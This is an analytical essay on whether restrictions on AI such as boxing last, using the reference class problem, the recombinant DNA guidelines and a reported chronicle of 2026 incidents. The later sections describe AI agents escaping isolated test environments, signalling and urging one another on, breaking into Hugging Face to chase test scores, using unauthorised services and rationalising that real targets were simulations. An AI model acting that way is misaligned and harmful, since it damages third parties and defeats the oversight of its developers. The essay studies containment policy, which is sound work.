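Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 20-year-old ambulance driver will crash this year. Twenty-year-olds may crash often, while professional drivers rarely do. A narrower class matches the case more closely but has fewer members, and the insurer may have too few 20-year-old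 ambulance drivers on its books to estimate a rate from them alone.

Many philosophers consider the problem fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that versions of the rival views face it too, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling a forecast a personal opinion, because the opinion still rests on comparisons.

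An insurer with a million customers can test which groupings best predict crashes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once makes it easier to choose a comparison group, although statistics alone cannot settle the choice for an individual case. Restrictions on powerful AI are too few and too varied for this approach to help forecasters much.

### Where to file AI boxing

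AI boxing could go into at least four classes, and each suits a different question.

| Reference class | How boxing counts | Question the class suits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals | One proposal that developers did not adopt | How often does a proposal come to anything? |
| Voluntary industry practices | Software sandboxes belong; sealed machines do not, because no company is known to have used them | How long do companies keep up practices that nobody forces on them? |
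| Containment rules | Sealed machines do not belong, because nobody made them a rule for AI | How well do rules for isolating dangerous things hold? |
| Forecasts about industry | One wrong forecast, if anyone made it | How well do people predict what companies will do? |

The claim that restrictions on AI do not last is about practices and rules. Boxing in the strict sense is only a proposal, and perhaps also a forecast.

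The failure rate for restrictions on AI depends on whether proposals that were never adopted count. Suppose researchers have proposed 20 restrictions. Developers never adopted 15 of them and later dropped two of the five they did adopt. The failure rate is 85% (17 of 20) if every proposal counts, but 40% (two of five) if only adopted restrictions count.

Both figures are correct. Someone deciding whether to spend a year campaigning for a new restriction needs to know how often proposals take effect and last, so the 85% is the relevant figure, while the 40% is for judging whether a restriction already in force will survive. Anyone who cites the 85% to show that restrictions do not last is mostly counting restrictions that were never adopted, which make up 75 of the 85 percentage points.

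Adding boxing as a twenty-first proposal raises the first rate from 85% to about 86%. The second rate stays at 40% because it covers only adopted proposals, and nobody adopted boxing.

Other classification decisions have larger effects. If six of the 15 unadopted proposals were conditional on dangers that have not yet appeared, they should be left out of the count until those dangers appear, and the first rate becomes 11 out of 14, or 79%. If one of the two dropped restrictions was a temporary measure that had served its purpose, the second rate falls to 20%. Because only five restrictions were adopted, reclassifying a single disputed case changes the second rate by 20 points.

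A forecast of how long a law on AI would last should be based on laws that legislatures passed and companies disliked. The 20 cases include no such laws, so neither figure is right for this forecast.

### Cases that people choose for their endings

People tend to cite boxing because they know how it turned out. It also makes a good story, because companies connected AI to the internet themselves after all the debate about whether it could escape. If they had boxed their models, few people would bring it up now. We can learn how a restriction fails from a case chosen because it failed, but we can't use that case to estimate how often restrictions fail.

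People arguing about whether restraint is possible also rarely mention routine restrictions. OpenAI has since 2023 kept some isolation around the code that ChatGPT runs, and Anthropic requires two people to authorize certain actions. If the five adopted restrictions in the example were only the well-known ones, and companies had kept another 15 without comment, the failure rate among adopted restrictions would be two out of 20, or 10%. A pessimist could fairly object that companies keep routine measures because they impose little burden, so these measures are a poor guide to burdensome ones. That is a good reason to sort restrictions by burden, as long as the sorting comes before checking which ones lasted.

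In hindsight, people can also mistake a recommendation to box AI for a forecast that it would be boxed. Most documented forecasts were that it would not be, but once companies had put their models online, it was easy to remember that "everyone" had expected boxes. Counting only dated forecasts written beforehand avoids this error.

Someone arguing that restrictions succeed can make the same mistakes in reverse, by picking famous cases of restraint, leaving out the many proposals that came to nothing, and counting any technology we don't have as one that people chose not to build.

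In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but barely remember technologies that nobody built. When people do notice an abandoned technology, they may assume that it was never viable and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks this makes us underestimate how often restraint happens. But we could just as easily overestimate it, since some abandoned technologies really were useless.

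### Lists of technologies that people held back from

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used cases of restraint to argue that slowing AI deserved serious thought. She listed technologies that seemed valuable but had advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and early recombinant DNA research. She also listed vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

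Grace acknowledged guessing at the entries on the list and not having had time to review other possible ones. Some inspiration came from a spreadsheet by Maas, from *Paths Untaken* and from the language model GPT-3.

Grace was answering people who thought that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of, and a few examples selected this way are enough to refute that view. But Grace also concluded that deliberately slowing technologies for the sake of caution is "commonplace". A list of successes is weak support for that claim about frequency, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried to slow and could not.

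AI Impacts went on to collect cases more carefully. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, and then chose promising ones to study. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, three cases are marked as investigated:

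- **Geoengineering**, which might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and which scientists and environmental groups have held back by opposing experiments.
- **Nuclear power**, which some countries have restricted at a cost of $1–10 billion and thousands of lives a year.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and which might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives in the Covid pandemic.

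A further 11 entries, from airships to land mines, are marked as plausible but not investigated.

The project's definition includes only cases in which people resisted, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its list. The list is more useful for learning how restraint works. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) concluded that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulation supports them. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

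Korzekwa's biggest doubt was whether anyone had been strongly tempted. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by running challenge trials. If the companies did not stand to profit, their restraint is weak evidence of how companies that do will behave. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so these cases look more encouraging than they should.

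Critics of Grace's argument mostly accepted that people had slowed some technologies but disputed the comparison with AI. One pointed out that a slightly better AI is usually useful and harmless, and nobody knows which improvement will make it dangerous, so a single laboratory that thinks the next step is safe can carry on while all the others stop. Another noted that the public worries more about climate change and nuclear war than about AI, yet countries still burn fossil fuels and keep their arsenals. Someone suggested in reply that fossil fuels are hard to give up because the whole economy depends on them, whereas governments could easily restrict genetically modified crops while they were still new, which fits the argument from habit.

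Another critic argued that none of Grace's examples combined three features of AI: a danger on which scientists do not yet agree, very large economic costs from stopping, and a need for fast worldwide coordination. If that is right, a comparison class requiring all three features has no cases from which to calculate a failure rate. The critic would need to explain how these pressures would make restrictions fail, because there would be no record of restrictions failing under all three.

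Maas's own collection had grown to about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. Governments gave up some of the technologies because of danger or treaties, but high costs or bureaucratic rivalry ended others. One reader questioned Maas's explanation that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. The reader wondered whether poor batteries were to blame, which would mean the case did not involve restraint.

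One of Maas's examples is stronger than the rest because it includes the cases where restraint failed and states built the bomb. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A critic can still dispute why they abandoned them or which cases should count.

### Recombinant DNA, a containment rule that scientists adopted

Recombinant DNA is the technology on Grace's list most like AI boxing, because scientists agreed to keep something possibly dangerous inside a container. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined in new combinations, for instance to make bacteria produce insulin. In 1973 scientists began to worry that they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150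 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks.

According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, scientists at the meeting adopted two principles. Researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The scientists knew that their estimates were partly guesswork, and *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* recounts that they expected to re-examine the containment levels as knowledge improved.

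The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Talbot, an NIH official, explains that the guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Biological containment meant using microbes that would survive poorly outside the laboratory.

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. NIH described P1 as a laboratory with standard equipment and no special containment technology. P2 added modest precautions. According to Time's *Doomsday*, a P3 laboratory had air locks, limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air. P4 was for work with potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens, and researchers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits.

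The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were not law. Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that they at first bound only research NIH supported. Other federal agencies then required the researchers they funded to comply, and most companies complied voluntarily. Some states and cities made their own rules. For example, Cambridge, Massachusetts, let research resume in 1977 under standards slightly stricter than NIH's.

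Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, thought the guidelines came just in time. He recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists." This supports the pessimists, since even worried scientists found a voluntary restriction hard to keep up for much more than a year. It also suggests that a modest penalty, the possible loss of a grant, can help a restriction last.

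NIH soon began to loosen the rules. Fredrickson thought they needed revising within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of bacteria, was to start an epidemic. The revision, which took until the end of 1978, exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for some work with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

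NIH relaxed the rules mainly because scientists had come to think the danger was smaller than they had feared, and the Asilomar meeting had provided for this. Someone counting failures might still call it abandonment, because within about five years most of the research no longer fell under the rules. Self-interest probably played a part too, since scientists found the rules irksome, and their lobbying helped reduce Congress's interest in passing a law. Yet when two scientists proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary and remove all penalties, the NIH advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

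The same history can also produce very different failure rates, depending on what counts as one restriction.

| Restriction | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Pause on certain experiments | Scientists ended it as planned |
| Voluntary agreements at Asilomar | Weakening by 1976, when NIH issued guidelines |
| NIH guidelines for funded research | Kept until at least 1982, but relaxed several times |
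| Voluntary compliance by companies | Most companies were complying in 1982 |
| Twelve bills in Congress in 1977–78 | None reached a vote of either house |

An optimist could count the whole episode as one successful restriction, while a pessimist could count 16 restrictions with a failure rate of 81%, because the 12 bills and the Asilomar agreements failed. The pessimist's count is misleading because the bills were competing ways to do the same job, and Congress was very unlikely to pass all 12. Boxing has a similar problem, since its many versions could count as one unadopted proposal or as a dozen.

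Recombinant DNA research resembles AI isolation. The danger was hypothetical, the researchers themselves raised it, and they graded containment by risk, much as Babcock and colleagues later proposed for AI. Most of the burden fell on the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

The differences mostly make AI harder to contain. NIH paid for most of the affected research, whereas the largest AI developers do not depend on government grants. Containment also did little harm to the product, because a company could keep its bacteria in a sealed vessel and sell the insulin. An AI agent, however, is valuable largely because it acts outside the container. It may also search for weaknesses in its containment, which bacteria cannot do. Finally, K-12 stayed weak while scientists learned more about it, but AI models become more capable every year, so developers have less reason to expect that experience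 will let them loosen containment.

Competition from abroad was also milder than it might have been. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, scientific advisers in Europe let each country choose between the American guidelines and a British set, so a laboratory that moved to escape one set might well have come under the other. AI companies have no assurance that their foreign rivals will face similar rules.

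The episode therefore shows that researchers can adopt containment, keep it for years and relax it in response to evidence. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies would do the same when containment costs them more and no funder enforces the rules.

### A rule for deciding which cases count

A researcher who wants an honest failure rate should decide which cases to include before looking at how they ended. For the question of whether adopted restrictions last, a case could count if it meets these conditions:

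- An identifiable company, funder or government put the restriction into force.
- A document from the time sets out what the restriction required, and of whom.
- Any condition for applying it has arisen.
- The researcher found it through a search that would have turned it up whatever happened to it, such as reading every safety policy that the largest AI companies published between two dates.

The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as one restriction, how long it must last, and which endings are failures. For example, a rule that a company relaxes because the danger has shrunk should not count the same as one it drops because a rival has caught up.

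Strict inclusion rules are also risky, because a person can keep adding conditions until every awkward case is excluded. In *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against this in the history of technology, where people dismiss societies that took an unusual path as not truly technological. Maas prefers to include cases and then argue about how much weight they deserve. Someone who dislikes the lesson of boxing could likewise say that it was never a "real" restriction. Anyone writing an inclusion rule today also knows how boxing ended, so the fairest test is to apply the same rule to cases whose outcomes the researcher has not yet looked up.

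Boxing in the strict sense does not meet the first condition of the rule above. Anthropic's original scaling policy, OpenAI's block on internet access for Codex, and the NIH guidelines all meet the first three. But these cases are well known partly because of what happened to them, so they would also have to turn up in a systematic search before anyone used them to calculate a rate.

If the question were instead how often developers adopt safety proposals, a case would count only if, first, somebody had published a proposal clear enough for a developer to follow. Altman's proposal for air gaps would still not qualify, because his checkpoint was too vague. Conditional advice would not count until its condition was met, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's call for physical controls on oracles was unconditional.

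Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey would be a good place to start looking for comparison cases, because they gathered proposals for controlling advanced AI before anyone knew which ones companies would adopt. Boxing is one of those proposals, and its strict form counts as one case of non-adoption. To calculate a rate of non-adoption, a researcher would have to find out what happened to all the others.

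## What happened in 2026 when models could break out

Much of the early advice about isolating AI applied only to systems that ordinary safeguards might not contain, and for years developers could reply that their models were too weak to escape those safeguards. By 2026 they could no longer say this. OpenAI observed in July that its earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside it. This makes 2026 the first real test of whether developers would isolate their models once ordinary sandboxes no longer contained them.

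### An escape in April and a general release in June

In April, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a test sandbox, and it succeeded. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model then messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done online. The episode showed that the model could leave a sandbox when told to, but not that it would try to leave unprompted.

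Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview kept models of that class off general sale for only about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, another model of that class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had moved from limiting who could use such a model to limiting what most people could do with it, and neither limit isolated the model.

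In early April, Anthropic made stronger security its top priority, ahead of research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It did most of this work before July. It later admitted that the effort had overlooked its model tests, especially those run by outside partners.

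### The breaches of the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI (2026) called it "highly isolated". The models got out, though nobody had told them to, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the research model that later did most of the damage. On 12 May one agent left a message for others that should have been working separately, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' messages. They closed some of the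 routes, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and agents were online again by 8 July.

Between 10 and 12 July the agents got into Hugging Face and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents already had full control of one of its research clusters. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

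The agents were trying to do well on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Babcock and colleagues had imagined almost exactly this in 2016, with an AI that leaves its simulated game console just to score more points.

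They had also wanted containers that would stop experiments running side by side from signalling to one another, which OpenAI's environment failed to do. This had serious consequences because agents could share discoveries, continue one another's work and influence one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission. The agents in 2026 got out without asking any human, and the persuasion that mattered was between agents, unlike in the role-playing games of 2002, where an AI had to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out.

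The barrier failed, and OpenAI was also running these tests without the software it used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gotten into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the machines online, so the models had not broken out. Anthropic later found a fourth case that it had missed in its first search.

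The three models in the original cases responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it was convinced that its target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. In July it thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later it blamed its security practices but also the models' tendency to rationalize and to act recklessly in pursuit of a narrow task.

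Irregular's mistake affected OpenAI too. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other laboratories. In all these cases, someone had planned to isolate the test but never did, so no working barrier failed.

### Pauses, and then a copy of the web

OpenAI tightened its controls within days of discovering the breach, "at the cost of research velocity". It stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before deciding whether to restart it.

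On 7 August OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High" on its scale. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the breach and Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had strengthened its sandboxes and arranged its networks so that a single failure should not give a model access to the internet. Astra had to meet the strictest requirements, and much of the work on it stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to a safer environment.

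OpenAI wrote that these measures came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. The measures count as at least medium containment on the scale that Babcock and colleagues proposed, because they noticeably slowed development. But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, but that neither was stopping.

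Anthropic also paused its tests of hacking ability and, for several weeks, the riskier forms of reinforcement learning on unreleased models. When tests resumed, it had software to detect a model trying to escape, block the action and alert a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment was offline. Testers should make sure that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution somewhere it should not.

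The new barriers soon failed at OpenAI, where a research model got onto the internet during a training run on 20 September. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the access as limited and blames a configuration error. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and restarted it on 1 October with additional safeguards.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would do all training of its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models now search and browse a saved copy of the web. OpenAI will keep the rule until it has better safeguards. It cannot yet isolate the models completely, because it needs some outside connections to run its tests and let people watch them.

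OpenAI also set teams of its strongest models to attack the new environment. They found flaws, including ways out of the small virtual machines that served as sandboxes and ways for separate agents to signal one another. OpenAI sent fixes to the affected software projects and added monitoring. It reported that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about yet.

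This went further towards AI boxing than anything OpenAI or Anthropic described before mid-2026. It still fell short of a sealed machine, and Chalmers would have objected that a copy of the web is full of human writing, which his leakproof world was supposed to keep out. Among the earlier proposals, it most closely matches the container that Babcock and colleagues recommended for developing and testing an AI before release. The saved copy also shows how engineering can make containment less burdensome, because a model can practise research on it without touching a live website. A model learning to make bookings or send messages would gain less, since saved pages don't respond to what it submits.

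### Whether tests need a live connection

Some of the summer's test environments were deliberately connected to the internet. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents live internet access while they tried to break into simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the institute wanted the agents to be able to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's.

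This is a serious argument. Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a hacker using the model will have a web connection. If testers test the model without one, they may underestimate what it can do and approve safeguards that are too weak, so strict isolation in the laboratory could make the public less safe.

The institute found 19 cases in which agents went beyond what it had authorized. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services that it did not need for the task. The rest involved another laboratory's models, and Anthropic has described unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. The testers had told the agents which systems were off limits but not how they could use the open internet. The testers noticed the activity three days after the tests began and contained it within about an hour.

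On 30 July, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that cybersecurity experts thought air-gapped test environments might now be essential for the models best at hacking. Hardly anyone had pressed developers for air-gapped testing when the models were weaker.

Anthropic at first asked the field to discuss how to weigh realism against risk. By the end of August it had decided that tests of hacking ability should be offline by default, except where testers could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds. In October it became stricter. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White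 House. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Anthropic went from an open question to a near-complete block in about ten weeks. It accepted some loss of realism to avoid harm that it considered small, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always choose usefulness over restriction. But these were tests rather than products, so no customer was paying for the realism.

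### The public release of Astra

OpenAI's treatment of its customers suggests the opposite. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability and limited some of its functions at release. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders and, through a setup error, given the models extra starting access. It thought the result supported OpenAI's rating.

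As with ChatGPT agent, the release did not clearly break OpenAI's 2024 rule, because the rating describes the model's ability before safeguards. But few readers in 2024 would have guessed the company would sell a "Critical" model two years later.

Customers did not get a boxed model. OpenAI's October announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, applies to training and testing, which it distinguishes from customers' use of released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra could steer a simulated robot, so at least some outsiders could connect an Astra model to other software. It is less clear how freely an ordinary user's copy of GPT-6 Astra could act on the live internet, and how reckless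 the release looks depends on that.

What OpenAI learned from the July breach makes the release easier to defend. The models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews used in a product. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. If that holds for Astra, the model is more dangerous in the laboratory than in a customer's hands, and a careful company might isolate it during testing but rely on filters when customers use it.

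Filters and instructions address what a model does when its owner wants it to behave, but they protect less well against a thief who steals the model or a user who finds a way round the filters. Either event would be worse if the model had "Critical" hacking ability.

### Sorting the events

The table classifies the year's main events. Several fit more than one class, because a company can restrict a model in one way and free it in another.

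| Date in 2026 | Event | Class |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | Adoption of a limit on users, not of isolation |
| April | Mythos Preview leaves a sandbox after researchers tell it to try | Breach, as part of a test |
| From April | Anthropic blocks outgoing traffic from its clusters by default | Adoption |
| June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use | Relaxation of the limit on users; continued non-adoption of isolation |
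| May to July | OpenAI's models leave their environments and attack Hugging Face | Breach |
| Reported in July | Claude models attack real systems from tests left online | Adopted, but not carried out |
| July | UK AI Security Institute tests models with a live connection | Continued non-adoption, for realism |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training and isolates its networks | Adoption |
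| September | An OpenAI research model gets online during training | Breach |
| October | OpenAI resumes its most advanced training | End of a temporary pause |
| October | Anthropic takes internal evaluations offline | Adoption |
| October | OpenAI announces offline training for its most advanced models | Adoption |
| Autumn | OpenAI sells a model that it rates "Critical" | Continued non-adoption of isolation |

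Companies adopted isolation only for training, testing or their own computers, and they most clearly refused it for products. Before 2026 they did nearly the reverse, putting sandboxes around products but isolating models inconsistently in the laboratory.

The breaches also give us our first look at what happens to stronger isolation after a developer adopts it. The result is discouraging, since a model got out of OpenAI's improved environment within about a month of the August announcement. But OpenAI responded to each breach by strengthening the barrier, whereas if the argument from boxing were right, we would expect it to give up.

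### Foresight, harm or fear of the courts

The two companies' reasons for isolating their models matter, because a company that waits for an accident before acting may be too late if the accident is large enough.

Anthropic's work in April is the best evidence of foresight. Anthropic began it because it expected its use of AI agents to outgrow its defences, and did so more than three months before OpenAI disclosed the breach. But part of the aim was to stop human attackers from stealing its models, and Anthropic overlooked the tests in which Claude had already started to attack real organizations.

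OpenAI missed a chance to show foresight in late May, when its staff first saw agents on the internet. It imposed strict controls after its models had broken into another company. It showed more foresight with Astra, imposing extra requirements because of what the model might do, before any known harm. OpenAI introduced the October rule after an incident in which a model got only limited access, without waiting for a second disaster.

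OpenAI also had reason to fear legal trouble. Modern Action's *OpenAI pauses parts of training after AI-agent breach* (2026), a digest of news reports from 19 August, reports that lawmakers and state attorneys general were already seeking explanations. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese news bulletin, says OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Any of those organizations might have grounds for complaint.

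On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The warning signs that OpenAI missed in May are likely to matter to that claim. The suit did not cause OpenAI's move to offline training, which the company had announced more than three weeks earlier. The prospect of a suit may have contributed, because a company whose models have just attacked another business can expect legal action.

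The harm already done best explains the timing, since OpenAI imposed its first controls within days and tightened them again after the September escape. Fear of the courts probably added to the pressure. If that fear was decisive, the isolation is weaker evidence that developers will restrain themselves voluntarily, but better evidence that the law can make them do so, which the argument from boxing was supposed to cast doubt on.

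### A second round of the calculation

The absence of boxing before 2026 raised the probability of H1 (developers refuse burdensome restrictions even when they know the danger) only from 50% to 52%, leaving 48% for H0 (developers accept such restrictions once the danger is plain). After July, developers could no longer think their models harmless, so the new evidence is stronger. The probabilities are again illustrative.

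Suppose a developer would isolate its training with probability 0.3 if H1 is true and 0.7 if H0 is true. The H1 figure is well above zero because even a reluctant company may act after an embarrassing accident. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, which lowers belief in H1 from 52% to about 32%.

Now add the release of a model rated "Critical". Suppose that this had a probability of 0.95 under H1 and 0.6 under H0. The ratio is about 1.58, and belief in H1 rises again to about 42%. In odds, the whole calculation is:

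odds of H1 = (0.98 ÷ 0.90) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.95 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.74

Other people could reasonably choose different numbers. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Isolation: probability under H1 and H0 | Release: probability under H1 and H0 | Belief in H1 after isolation | Belief in H1 after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.6 | 32% | 42% |
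| Legal pressure would have moved even a reluctant company | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.6 | 44% | 55% |
| Filters are a reasonable substitute for isolating a product | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.85 | 32% | 34% |
| A careful company would almost certainly have held the model back | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.3 | 32% | 60% |

The final figure ranges from 34% to 60%, mostly because of disagreement about Astra. It should be near the bottom of that range for someone who thinks ChatGPT's safeguards work as well on Astra as they did in OpenAI's repeat of the July test, and nearer the top for someone who expects thieves or determined users to get around them.

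Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, under each hypothesis, isolating the training did not change the probability of the release. That is doubtful, because OpenAI may have isolated its training partly so that it could keep releasing models. If so, the second probability under H0 should be higher than 0.6, and the release is weaker evidence about H1.

Developers may accept burdensome restrictions in the laboratory but refuse them in products, where they would lose customers. This third hypothesis fits the events of 2026 better than H0 or H1. Such a developer might isolate its training with probability 0.7, as under H0, and release the model with probability 0.95, as under H1. If each hypothesis starts at one third, the two observations raise this one to about 49% and leave H0 at 31% and H1 at 21%. The comparison unfairly favors the third hypothesis, because it is easy to design a hypothesis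 around events that have already happened. But the hypothesis also agrees with the older argument about usefulness, since isolating training takes research time, while isolating an assistant leaves the company without a product.

All these numbers rest mostly on evidence from one company, OpenAI, between May and November 2026. Anthropic took similar steps, but they are not independent evidence, because it began its review of tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's behaviour after a humiliating accident may be a poor guide to how it would act in a calmer year, or how a competitor without such an accident would act. OpenAI's offline rule was also only six weeks old in early December, and OpenAI itself will decide when its safeguards are good enough to lift the rule.
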